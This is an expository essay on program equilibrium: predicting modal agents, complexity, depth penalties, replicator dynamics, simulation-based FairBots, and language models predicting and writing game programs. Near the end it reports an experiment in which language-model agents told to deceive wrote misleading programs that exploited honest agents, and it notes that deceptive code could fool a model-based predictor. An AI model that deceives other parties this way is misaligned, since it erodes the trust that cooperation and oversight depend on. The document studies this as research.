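Predicting one match takes polynomial time, so the time needed to predict a tournament depends mainly on how many matches it contains. Suppose that 1,000 rank-0 agents have ten boxes each and that every agent plays every agent, including itself, which makes 500,500 matches. Two agents have at most 20 boxes between them, so their actions settle by world 20, and a program has to evaluate at most 21 worlds per match. The whole tournament takes at most 500,500 × 21, or about 10.5 million, evaluations of two short formulas each, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

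The number of pairings grows with the square of the population. A million such agents would need about 10¹³ evaluations, a million times as many as the smaller tournament. If the smaller tournament took one second, this one would take about twelve days.

Rank-0 agents whose formulas are equivalent in GL act alike against every modal opponent, so a program can treat them as one agent. If no formula has a box inside another box, there are only 16 different agents, and 136 matches cover a population of any size.

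Reference agents add little computation if the program stores its results. Suppose that 1,000 rank-1 agents all consult DefectBot, so each pairing depends on how both players fare against DefectBot. With DefectBot included, the tournament has 501,501 matches. A program that recomputed the matches against DefectBot for every pairing would evaluate about 1.5 million.

Programs with a limit on proof length have no such shortcut, and so far each of their pairings has needed its own proof. The nine programs in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* required 45 theorems, and a thousand programs would require 500,500.

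### Games with many players

*Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* defines modal agents for games with any number of players. An agent's formula can refer to what each other player does, and to what they would do if a lower-rank agent took this agent's place. It can't refer to what would happen if another player dropped out, although according to the post, allowing this would not affect its results.

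Rank-0 agents consider no replacements, so there is only one line-up to evaluate. If twenty agents have ten boxes each, there are 200 boxes in total, so the evaluation needs at most 201 worlds and 201 × 20 = 4,020 formula evaluations.

For example, suppose each of 20 agents cooperates if PA proves that all the others cooperate. They all cooperate at world 0, and therefore at every later world. If DefectBot replaces one of them, the other 19 still cooperate at world 0 but defect from world 1 on.

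The work can grow much faster if the agents also consider what would happen with DefectBot in their place. For n players:

1. Predicting player 1 requires knowing what the others do when DefectBot takes player 1's place.
2. In that line-up, player 2's formula refers to what happens when DefectBot takes player 2's place as well. This requires a line-up with two DefectBots.
3. The same goes for every player still in place, so replacing one player after another leads to every possible set of replacements.
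4. Each player is either in place or not, so there are 2ⁿ line-ups.

For two players there are four, as in a match between two PrudentBots. For 20 players there are 1,048,576.

If all the players submit the same formula, and it treats the other players alike, only the number of DefectBots matters. That number can be anything from 0 to n, so there are n + 1 different line-ups, or 21 for 20 players. If ten players use one such formula and ten use another, there are 11 × 11 = 121 line-ups. The count stays polynomial in n as long as the number of different formulas is fixed.

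A program can sometimes skip most of the line-ups. A natural many-player PrudentBot cooperates if PA proves that all the others cooperate and PA+1 proves that at least one of them would defect if DefectBot took the agent's place. If a line-up contains a DefectBot, the first test fails from world 1 on, so the second no longer matters. For 20 copies of this agent, the program therefore needs only the original line-up and one with a single DefectBot to show that all 20 cooperate.

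No such shortcut is likely to work for all agents, because these games can encode quantified Boolean formulas. Let xᵢ be true if player i is in place and false if DefectBot has replaced it.

- Every player still in place cooperates at world 0, and DefectBot defects. An extra player can therefore read off all the values xᵢ. From world 1 on, it cooperates if the part of the formula after the quantifiers is true for those values.
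- Player n compares what the extra player does in two line-ups, one with player n in place and one with DefectBot instead. For "there is a value of xₙ", player n cooperates if the extra player cooperates in at least one of them. For "for every value of xₙ", it requires both.
- Player n − 1 does the same with player n's action, and so on down to player 1, which ends up cooperating exactly when the whole formula is true.

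Deciding whether such formulas are true is PSPACE-complete, so predicting these games is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The prediction problem is also in PSPACE, because a program can recompute an action each time it is needed instead of storing a million line-ups.

### Which agents would the players submit?

Even if we can predict what given agents will do, we may not know which agents the players would choose. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, it is a strong Nash equilibrium for one player to submit FairBot and the other PrudentBot. This means that no group of players, whether one player or both, can make all its members better off by switching agents.

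Other games have no strong equilibrium. In the post's example, three pirates each propose a way to divide ten gold coins. If at least two proposals match, the pirates divide the coins that way, and otherwise the coins go overboard. Whatever the three do, some pair could gain by agreeing to take the third pirate's share, and this remains true when the players submit modal agents. Barasz and colleagues had listed such bargaining among the open problems, and noted that it is easier to imagine two agents agreeing to cooperate than three agreeing on how to split a prize.

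Matching pennies does not even have an ordinary Nash equilibrium. The proof used PerseveranceBot, which at each world takes the action that would have beaten its opponent at the previous one. For opponents of rank 0, we can easily calculate how far along the chain this agent has to look. Once the opponent's boxes stay the same for two steps in a row, the whole match has settled. Ten boxes can change at most ten times, so they settle by world 20. A version of PerseveranceBot that stops adjusting after world 20 still beats every rank-0 agent with at most ten boxes. But an opponent that looks further along the chain can beat this version, so neither player has a final best choice.

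A different problem arises in a Prisoner's Dilemma where exploiting a cooperator gives a payoff of 10 instead of 3. Two PrudentBots are still in equilibrium and get 2 each, but they would average 5 each if a fair coin decided who exploits whom. If they can only randomise separately, they do best when each cooperates with probability 4/7, which gives each an average of about 3.29.

Modal agents can create the coin themselves. Player 1 chooses at random between two agents, X₁ and X₂, and player 2 between Y₁ and Y₂:

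- X₁ cooperates at world 0 and X₂ defects there. Both end up doing the opposite of what their opponent does.
- Y₁ ends up cooperating if its opponent cooperated at world 0, and Y₂ if its opponent defected there.

X₁ therefore exploits Y₁, and X₂ exploits Y₂. In the other two pairings, the Y agent exploits the X agent. If each player chooses between their two agents with equal probability, each gets 10 half the time and 0 otherwise.

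This is not yet an equilibrium, because player 2 could submit DefectBot, which exploits both X₁ and X₂. The post fixes this by using infinitely many versions of the four agents. Each version also checks whether certain earlier versions would exploit its opponent, and defects if they would not. Each version is chosen with 0.9 times the probability of the one before. The result is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's expected payoff is 5.

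The post also proves that no equilibrium can give either player more than 2 unless that player chooses among agents of unboundedly high rank. So a tournament with a finite list of agents cannot contain the better equilibrium, even though every match in it is computable. Agents that randomise their own actions have an equilibrium in every finite game whose payoffs are algebraic numbers. But in this game, any equilibrium that cannot be improved for one player without hurting the other still needs agents of unboundedly high rank.

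### Paying to predict

So far, FairBot could examine its opponent without penalty. Scott Garrabrant proposed a model that lowers an agent's payoff for having this ability. An agent's depth is the number of boxes nested inside each other in its formula, or the depth of its deepest reference agent if that is greater. Each agent loses ε for every level of depth. The table shows the payoff to the agent on the left against the agent at the top, before this deduction.

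| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | ε |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2ε |

Even a tiny penalty ε means that two FairBots are no longer in equilibrium, because against FairBot, CooperateBot gets 2 and FairBot gets only 2 − ε. But DefectBot is the best reply to both CooperateBot and DefectBot. If players can't randomise, mutual DefectBot is the only equilibrium among these four agents. Garrabrant believes this holds for all modal agents but has not proved it.

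If players can randomise, Garrabrant proved that for small ε the four agents have exactly three equilibria:

- Everyone plays DefectBot and gets 1.
- Everyone plays FairBot with probability ε and DefectBot otherwise, and still gets only 1 on average.
- Everyone mixes CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, and gets 2 − ε.

The shares in the third equilibrium follow from the table. Let c, f and p be the probabilities of CooperateBot, FairBot and PrudentBot. Against this mixture,

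- CooperateBot gets 2c + 2f, which is 2 − 2p,
- FairBot gets 2 − ε,
- PrudentBot gets 3c + 2f + 2p − 2ε, which is 2 + c − 2ε.

A player is willing to mix the three only if all three earn the same payoff, which requires p = ε/2 and c = ε. For ε = 0.1, the mixture is 10% CooperateBot, 5% PrudentBot and 85% FairBot, and each player gets 1.9. DefectBot would get only 1.2 against this mixture.

CooperateBot avoids the penalty for checking by not checking its opponent at all, and FairBot avoids part of it by not checking how its opponent treats DefectBot. PrudentBot makes both checks and recovers the extra penalty by exploiting CooperateBot. Two levels of checking are enough, so the agents don't need a third level to enforce the second, or further levels beyond that.

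There are three equilibria when ε is below 1/4. When ε is between 1/4 and 1/3, there is a fourth, which includes all four agents. At ε = 0.3, this fourth equilibrium has 30% CooperateBot, 10% DefectBot, 50% FairBot and 10% PrudentBot, and gives each player a payoff of 1.6. The mixture without DefectBot gives 1.7.

Garrabrant also proved that the third equilibrium survives if players may submit any modal agent. Before paying its charge, no agent can get more than 2 + ε against the mixture, so an agent of depth 2 or more can't end up with more than 2 − ε. The only agents of depth 0 are CooperateBot and DefectBot. An agent X of depth 1 would have to exploit CooperateBot and still cooperate with FairBot. The chain of worlds shows that this is impossible:

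1. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. X must then cooperate with FairBot at every world, including world 1.
2. Since X has no nested boxes, its action at world 1 depends only on what its opponent does at world 0. FairBot and CooperateBot both cooperate with everyone there, so X also cooperates with CooperateBot at world 1.
3. CooperateBot does the same thing at every world, so X's boxes do not change after world 1. X therefore really does cooperate with CooperateBot.

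Depth is a crude measure of the work prediction takes. FairBot loses the same ε against CooperateBot as against another FairBot, although proving that CooperateBot cooperates takes much less work. A penalty based on proof length would be more realistic, but the outcomes would then depend on details that GL does not represent.

### Where a population goes

A population that changes over time need not reach any of these equilibria. The standard model of such change is the replicator equation,

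dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄),

where xᵢ is the share of agents of type i, πᵢ is their average payoff against a randomly chosen member of the population, and π̄ is the average payoff of the whole population. Types that do better than average become more common. A type that is absent at the start never appears.

All three of Garrabrant's equilibria are also resting points of the population, but only the first is stable. When almost all agents are DefectBots, the few FairBots rarely meet each other, so they gain too little from cooperating to offset their penalty. In a population of only DefectBots and FairBots, FairBots spread if their share is above ε and die out if it is below. At the second equilibrium, their share is exactly ε.

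Near the third equilibrium, CooperateBots and PrudentBots behave like prey and predators. CooperateBots gain on FairBots when PrudentBots make up less than ε/2 of the population, and PrudentBots gain on FairBots when CooperateBots make up more than ε. In Garrabrant's simulation, the population slowly spiralled outwards from the equilibrium, though he did not prove that it must.

A short calculation confirms it for the replicator equation. Without DefectBots, the equations for small deviations in c and p have the matrix

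| | Effect of c | Effect of p |
|---|---|---|
| Change in c | −ε²/2 | −2ε(1 − ε) |
| Change in p | (ε/2)(1 − ε/2) | ε² |

The diagonal entries sum to ε²/2. Since this sum is positive, some small deviations from the equilibrium grow, and for small ε they spiral outward. With ε = 0.1, the deviation grows by about 19% with each turn around the equilibrium.

Behavior farther out is known only from simulation. For small ε, almost every starting population that contained all four types went into a large cycle. The population consisted almost entirely of FairBots most of the time. CooperateBots slowly became more common, PrudentBots spread by exploiting them, and FairBots then replaced the PrudentBots. DefectBots stayed very rare. The range of starting populations that ended in universal defection appeared to shrink as ε decreased.

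Garrabrant also simulated a population that grows by one agent at a time, where each newcomer is the type that would do best against the agents already there. Unless the population started with very few FairBots and PrudentBots, the newcomers alternated among FairBots, PrudentBots and CooperateBots, and none was a DefectBot.

Duclaux and colleagues applied the replicator equation to eight programs, some of which search for proofs of limited length while others simulate their opponents. Searching and simulating do not reduce a program's payoff. The payoffs are 3 for exploiting, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited. The equilibria fall into three groups. In one, both players always cooperate, and in another, both always defect. The third is a single mixture in which they both cooperate with probability 11/18. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, each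 player uses FB_k, the bounded FairBot, with probability at least 1/9.

With eight programs and randomly chosen starting shares, every simulated population ended in full cooperation. In some, only FB_k survived, but in most it coexisted with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, which simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result. With ten programs, 97.5% of the populations reached full cooperation. The outcomes of two of the 36 pairings among the eight programs depend on the open question about how long a proof of a failed search must be. If the answer is the opposite of the one assumed in the main analysis, 95.9% of the populations reach full cooperation.

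These populations could settle because the surviving programs all get 2 against each other. If searching through proofs reduced a program's payoff even slightly, CooperateBot would have an advantage over FB_k and the mixture would begin to shift. The contrast with Garrabrant's cycles therefore has more to do with whether prediction reduces payoffs than with whether the agents are bounded.

Duclaux and colleagues also varied how much information the programs receive about their opponents. Each program receives a probability for each possible opponent, and cooperates if the total probability of those it would cooperate with is at least α. Transparency runs from 0, where programs receive no information, to 1, where they receive their opponent's exact identity. With α = 0.8 and information based on how similarly programs behave, every population defected at a transparency of 0.47 and cooperated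 fully at 0.48. Programs with a higher α needed more transparency to cooperate, and those with α = 1 needed full transparency. In three narrow ranges of low transparency, populations cycled without settling.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) applies the same equation to agents run by language models. In all these studies, the match outcomes supply the payoffs, and the equation determines how the population shares change. With a complete table of outcomes, one can calculate the population at any given time as accurately as desired, but it may be impossible to determine what eventually happens to it.

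*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves this for the replicator equation with an arbitrary table of payoffs. The proof starts from a system of polynomial equations, built by Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, that describes a point moving on a 17-dimensional sphere. The system can simulate any computer program, and the point enters a certain region exactly when the program halts. The proof converts this system into a replicator equation in which the shares of the different types follow the same motion. So for some fixed table of payoffs, no algorithm can always tell whether a population will ever enter a given region, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

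Their table may need up to about 10¹⁷ types, although Andrade and colleagues expect far fewer would be enough. It can also contain any real numbers, while an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has only four payoffs. The theorem therefore does not show that a population of modal agents can be unpredictable in this way.

Modal agents also do not limit how complicated the pattern of cooperation can be. Each of 1,000 rank-0 agents can use its actions at ten low worlds to encode its own number in binary. At higher worlds, it can read its opponent's number and look up what to do in a list contained in its formula, so the agents can realise any table of who cooperates with whom. Nobody has shown whether such tables, with only four payoffs, are enough to make the long-run fate of a population undecidable.

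## Programs that are not written as logical formulas

World-by-world evaluation starts from each player's formula. Most programs are written as code without a formula, and no algorithm can find the right formula for every program.

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, rules out a general method for predicting what arbitrary programs will do. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and that some programs have and others don't. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. "Cooperates with FairBot" is a property of this kind. To see why it is undecidable, take any program e and write an agent that ignores its opponent, runs e, and then cooperates. This agent cooperates with FairBot exactly when e halts, so an algorithm that could decide whether any given agent cooperates with FairBot would solve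 the halting problem.

If every agent has to halt, anyone can find the outcome of a single match by running the two programs, however long that takes. Finding an agent's formula is still impossible in general. For any program e, there is an agent that always halts and works as follows. It runs e for as many steps as its opponent's source code has characters, defects if e has halted by then, and otherwise cooperates. If e never halts, the agent cooperates with everyone and its formula is ⊤. If e does halt, the agent defects against every sufficiently long opponent, so ⊤ is wrong. An algorithm that could always tell whether ⊤ was the right formula would again solve the halting problem.

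### From code to formula

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs. It doesn't stop anyone from proving what a particular program does, and an author can write a program so that this is easy. For example, to treat some program X as FB_k, the FairBot that searches proofs of at most k symbols, one has to prove three things about its code:

- The search covers every string of at most k symbols.
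- The proof checker accepts a string exactly when the string is a PA proof.
- The sentence that X tries to prove really means "the opponent cooperates with X". This requires X to refer correctly to its own code.

Together these give X(Y) ↔ □ₖY(X) for every opponent Y. Replacing □ₖ with □ is an idealisation, because no program that always halts fits FairBot's formula exactly. PA can prove that if PA were inconsistent, every boxed formula would be true and FairBot would cooperate with everyone. If a halting program had FairBot's formula and defected against DefectBot, then by tracing the program's steps PA could prove that it defects. PA would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. The same argument applies to every modal formula, so a halting program is a modal agent in the strict sense only if it does the same thing against everyone.

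When they announced their results, Barasz and colleagues called provability logic "analogous to" the class of programs that look for short proofs. The formula's prediction applies to a real program only as far as the results about limited proof search support it.

Duclaux and colleagues write their agents in a small language with ten building blocks. One of these searches for a proof of a stated hypothesis and specifies one action for success and another for failure. The hypothesis is written in the agent's text, so they don't have to extract formulas from code. Their Lean formalization still took about two months, although the programs are only a few lines long. They also cite a Lean library by A. M. Berns that covers the original modal agents, without limits on proof length.

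The programs people write for actual tournaments rarely take the form of logical formulas. *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), an interview with one of the main researchers in the field, describes a contest on the prediction-market site Manifold. Entrants submitted short JavaScript programs, which were disqualified if they ran too long. Many of the programs cooperated if they found text in their opponent's code that meant "I will cooperate with you". A program can contain such text and still defect, and Oesterheld thought the winner of an earlier tournament had done this.

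Large neural networks are even harder. Cooper and colleagues warn that proving anything about such an opponent's output may be difficult or impossible. But it is still possible to run the network.

### Running the opponent

The obvious program runs its opponent and copies the result, but two such programs simulate each other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed the ε-grounded FairBot as a simple remedy. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it runs its opponent with its own code as the input and copies the result.

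When two of these programs meet, each simulation has probability ε of being the last. The probability of exactly d simulations is (1 − ε)ᵈε, and the average number is (1 − ε)/ε, or roughly 1/ε. For ε = 0.01 the average is 99, but about one match in 150 runs at least 500 simulations deep. The innermost program cooperates, the program that simulated it copies that move, and so on up to the two players, so both always cooperate.

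Against DefectBot, ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with probability ε. If the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, DefectBot gets 1 + 2ε on average. A player who cooperates gets 2, so defecting is no better than cooperating as long as ε is at most 1/2. (Oesterheld's later work uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, for which the limit is 2/3.) In general, ε-grounded FairBot's probability of cooperating exceeds its opponent's by at most ε. FairBot has the stricter guarantee that it is never exploited, but it needs a proof about its opponent, which ε-grounded FairBot does not.

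Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. Cooperating outright corresponds to tit for tat's cooperative first move, and running the opponent corresponds to copying its last move. Other strategies that react only to the opponent's last move can be turned into programs in the same way, and they keep their main properties.

A simulation is also better evidence than a test on sample inputs. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game, where players can't read each other's programs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that outcome is mutual defection. Tests on sample inputs allow such a switch, because a program can behave well on those inputs and badly in the match. ε-grounded FairBot instead simulates its opponent on the input the opponent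 receives in the match.

The compute needed for a simulation depends on the opponent. Running FB_k means searching through up to 100ᵏ strings. Even between two copies of ε-grounded FairBot, Filan found the repeated simulation wasteful, because a smaller ε means more levels of simulation but doesn't lengthen a proof by Löb's theorem. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could skip the simulations by detecting that "cooperate" will pass unchanged through every level. But the compiler would then rely on a small proof about the opponent.

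### Simulators against provers

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) asks what happens if one player relies on simulation and the other on proofs. Let p mean that FairBot cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot, and let q mean that ε-grounded FairBot is certain to cooperate with FairBot. FairBot's definition gives p ↔ □q. ε-grounded FairBot either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so p → q. Together these give □q → q, and q follows by Löb's theorem. FairBot finds the proof of q, and both programs cooperate.

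ε-grounded FairBot isn't a modal agent, because it copies its opponent's action directly, with no box. Against FairBot, the box in FairBot's own formula is enough to settle the outcome.

CIMCIC cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Against ε-grounded FairBot, this statement follows directly from FairBot's definition, so CIMCIC can prove it without Löb's theorem.

PrudentBot needs a small change. It requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but ε-grounded FairBot sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version asks only for a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. If θ is at most 1 − ε, it cooperates with ε-grounded FairBot, and if θ is higher, it defects. (The note's proposition puts the case θ = 1 − ε on the wrong side, but its proof and final theorem have it right.)

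PA can prove how ε-grounded FairBot treats DefectBot without assuming that PA is consistent, because the proof only has to trace a short run of DefectBot. The corresponding proof about FairBot requires that assumption.

These proofs involve random programs, but statements in PA are definite statements about numbers. Oesterheld handles this by giving the program a string of random bits as an extra input. If ε = 1/8, for example, the program cooperates outright when the first three bits are all 0. A proof in PA then needs to cover only two cases, strings that begin with 000 and strings that don't.

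### Running more than one simulation

ε-grounded FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot. Oesterheld told Filan that this may be less of a mistake than it looks. A player might choose at random between CooperateBot, a program that cooperates only with those who cooperate with CooperateBot, a program that applies the same test one step further up, and so on. An opponent that exploited CooperateBot would then lose the cooperation of the second program.

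Suppose we want to exploit CooperateBot anyway. A simulating PrudentBot could cooperate outright with probability ε, as ε-grounded FairBot does. Otherwise, it would run its opponent against DefectBot and defect if the opponent cooperates there. If the opponent passes this test, the program would run it again, this time with its own code as the input, and copy the result. This program does badly against its own copy, because the copy cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε and so sometimes fails the test. Let c be the probability that the program cooperates with its copy. If every simulation uses fresh random numbers, then

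c = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − ε)c,

which gives c = 1/(2 − ε), or only about one half. A false alarm is rare at any one level, but there are many levels, and an alarm at one of them spreads upwards. Running the test twice, and defecting only if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot both times, raises c to about 99% for ε = 0.01.

Games with three players cause a worse problem. If each program simulates both of the others, it starts 2(1 − ε) new simulations on average. For ε = 0.1 that is 1.8, so simulations start faster than they end, and the whole process halts with probability only ε/(1 − ε), or 1/9.

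Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. Each program gets an endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1 and does the following:

1. It counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this T.
2. If T = 0, it acts at once.
3. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, with the first 1, 2, …, T numbers removed.
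4. It treats the results as the history of a repeated game and chooses its action accordingly.

With ε = 0.1 and the sequence 0.7, 0.4, 0.02, …, T is 2. The simulated programs receive sequences that start at 0.4 or at 0.02, so for them T is 1 or 0. Since T falls at every level, the simulations always end.

These programs can still take very long to run. With three players, a program with T = 10 produces a tree of 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 calls, including the first. For small ε, the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1. But each step of the history has only three different simulations, which makes 30 in all for T = 10. If the programs store the simulation results, the expected time is polynomial in 1/ε, provided that choosing an action from the history takes polynomial time. Storing the results of smaller matches makes world-by-world evaluation fast for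 the same reason.

If these programs share their random numbers, they can reach any combination of average payoffs that the game allows, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold that player down to. Without shared numbers, they can't always do this. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer, and if all cooperate, each gets 10. To punish a defector properly, the other two must hire lawyers at the same time. Suppose the first pirate submits a program that defects with probability 3/4, based on a random number that stays the same in all its simulations of the others. The others run this program with different random numbers, so each sees a defection 3/4 of the time, independently of what the first pirate really does. However they respond, the first pirate averages at least 10.65, so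 cooperation by all three isn't an equilibrium.

Cooper and colleagues prove that a very general class of simulation-based programs cannot avoid this limitation without shared randomness. Programs that compare source code can avoid it. The limitation disappears in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, such as a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

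In the version with shared numbers, each program also has private ones, and the other programs would ideally check whether its action depends on them. Rice's theorem applies here too, so no algorithm can decide this for every program. Cooper and colleagues therefore have their programs check whether a simulated program reads its private numbers at all, which they can observe while running it.

### Language models that read and write programs

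A language model can try to predict what a program will do by reading its code, without running it or proving anything about it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, by Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner, measures how well this works. Their test, SPARC, uses 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each one, the model must say whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the programs to find the right answers. They also tested the models on versions without comments and class names, and on versions in which a tool had scrambled every name.

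| Model | Original code | No class names or comments | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The models evidently followed the logic of the code rather than just recognising familiar names. They did worse on strategies that use randomness. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

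The test leaves out the hardest part of predicting an agent like FairBot, because the opponent is fixed and neither program reads the other. Running the strategies for ten rounds is also quick and always gives the right answer, so a model's judgement would be more useful where running the programs takes too long or never ends.

Even an imperfect reader could support cooperation. Suppose an agent cooperates whenever its reader predicts that the opponent will, and that the reader is wrong 12% of the time about cooperators and defectors alike. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a cooperator gets 1.76 on average against this agent and a defector gets 1.24. Cooperating gives the higher average payoff as long as the two error rates add up to less than one half. But this assumes that the opponent's author isn't trying to mislead the reader. Misleading code might well cause a language model to make the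 wrong prediction, whereas a correct proof checker never accepts a false proof.

In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote Python programs to play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's. Each program received its opponent's code and played ten rounds. The agents then saw each other's programs and wrote new ones, ten times in all. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to use deception where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs.

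Only the deceptive agents often wrote programs meant mainly to mislead. They and the plain payoff maximisers exploited the honest agents a little. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards. The agents still reacted to each other, since GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later programs to be independent of the opponent's previous program. The language model did the predicting between rounds, and the programs relied increasingly on the history of play. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and closer to tit for tat.

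Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a changing population. Plain payoff maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. The experiments involved no formal proofs, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner leave open whether code from language models can meet machine-checked standards of safety.

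*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) builds language models into the agents as "approximate interpreters" of the other players' code and presents this as a practical form of program equilibrium.

### Whether the modal model is out of date

Some researchers had moved on from modal agents well before these experiments. The forum post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation*, written by March 2017, describes a shift from proofs to probabilities at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers had worked on modal agents. MIRI's new tools included the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time, and the reflective oracle, an imaginary device that predicts the behavior of programs that may themselves consult it.

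The argument for using probabilities instead of proofs is that real agents seldom have proofs about each other, and that probabilities avoid some of the difficulties Löb's theorem creates for an agent trusting its own reasoning. But the switch also loses the cooperation that Löb's theorem makes possible. The post discusses a replacement for FairBot called NicerBot, which cooperates with a slightly higher probability than it expects from its opponent. An opponent can therefore defect occasionally while NicerBot still cooperates with certainty, so two NicerBots are not in equilibrium.

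The post suggests giving each player a prediction written as a string of Cs and Ds. The first letter predicts what the opponent will do, the second what the opponent predicts the player will do, and so on. To evaluate a match, one player starts with an empty string and chooses an action. The other player receives that action as its prediction and chooses its own, and they continue alternating. The long-run frequencies of their actions give the outcome. A FairBot that cooperates on an empty string and otherwise copies the first letter cooperates with itself and ends up defecting against DefectBot. The post also gives a version of PrudentBot that exploits CooperateBot.

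The empty string is needed because two agents that copy accurate predictions of each other could both cooperate or both defect. For modal agents, Löb's theorem determines which outcome occurs without an extra rule.

A comment below the post makes two objections. The first is that the outcomes are not computable in general, even if each strategy looks at only a finite part of its string. Consider a strategy that cooperates if a given program halts in fewer steps than its string has letters. If the program halts, the strategy eventually always cooperates, and otherwise it never does. Predicting it means solving the halting problem. (The commenter expects the outcomes to be computable if each strategy comes with a provable limit on how far it looks.)

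The second objection is that real agents have no oracle to supply their predictions, so they would have to compute the predictions themselves and prove that their opponent was following the same scheme. Two agents doing this would need the circular kind of proof that Löb's theorem provides, and they could use such a proof to cooperate directly.

Modal agents therefore remain useful as a case with an exact solution. Each match has one outcome, and an algorithm finds it in polynomial time. It is less certain how much one can infer from this about other agents. Filan sees the proofs as a stand-in for good beliefs, and hopes, but is not sure, that something like Löb's theorem holds for unproven beliefs. Oesterheld agrees that the model is partly a metaphor.
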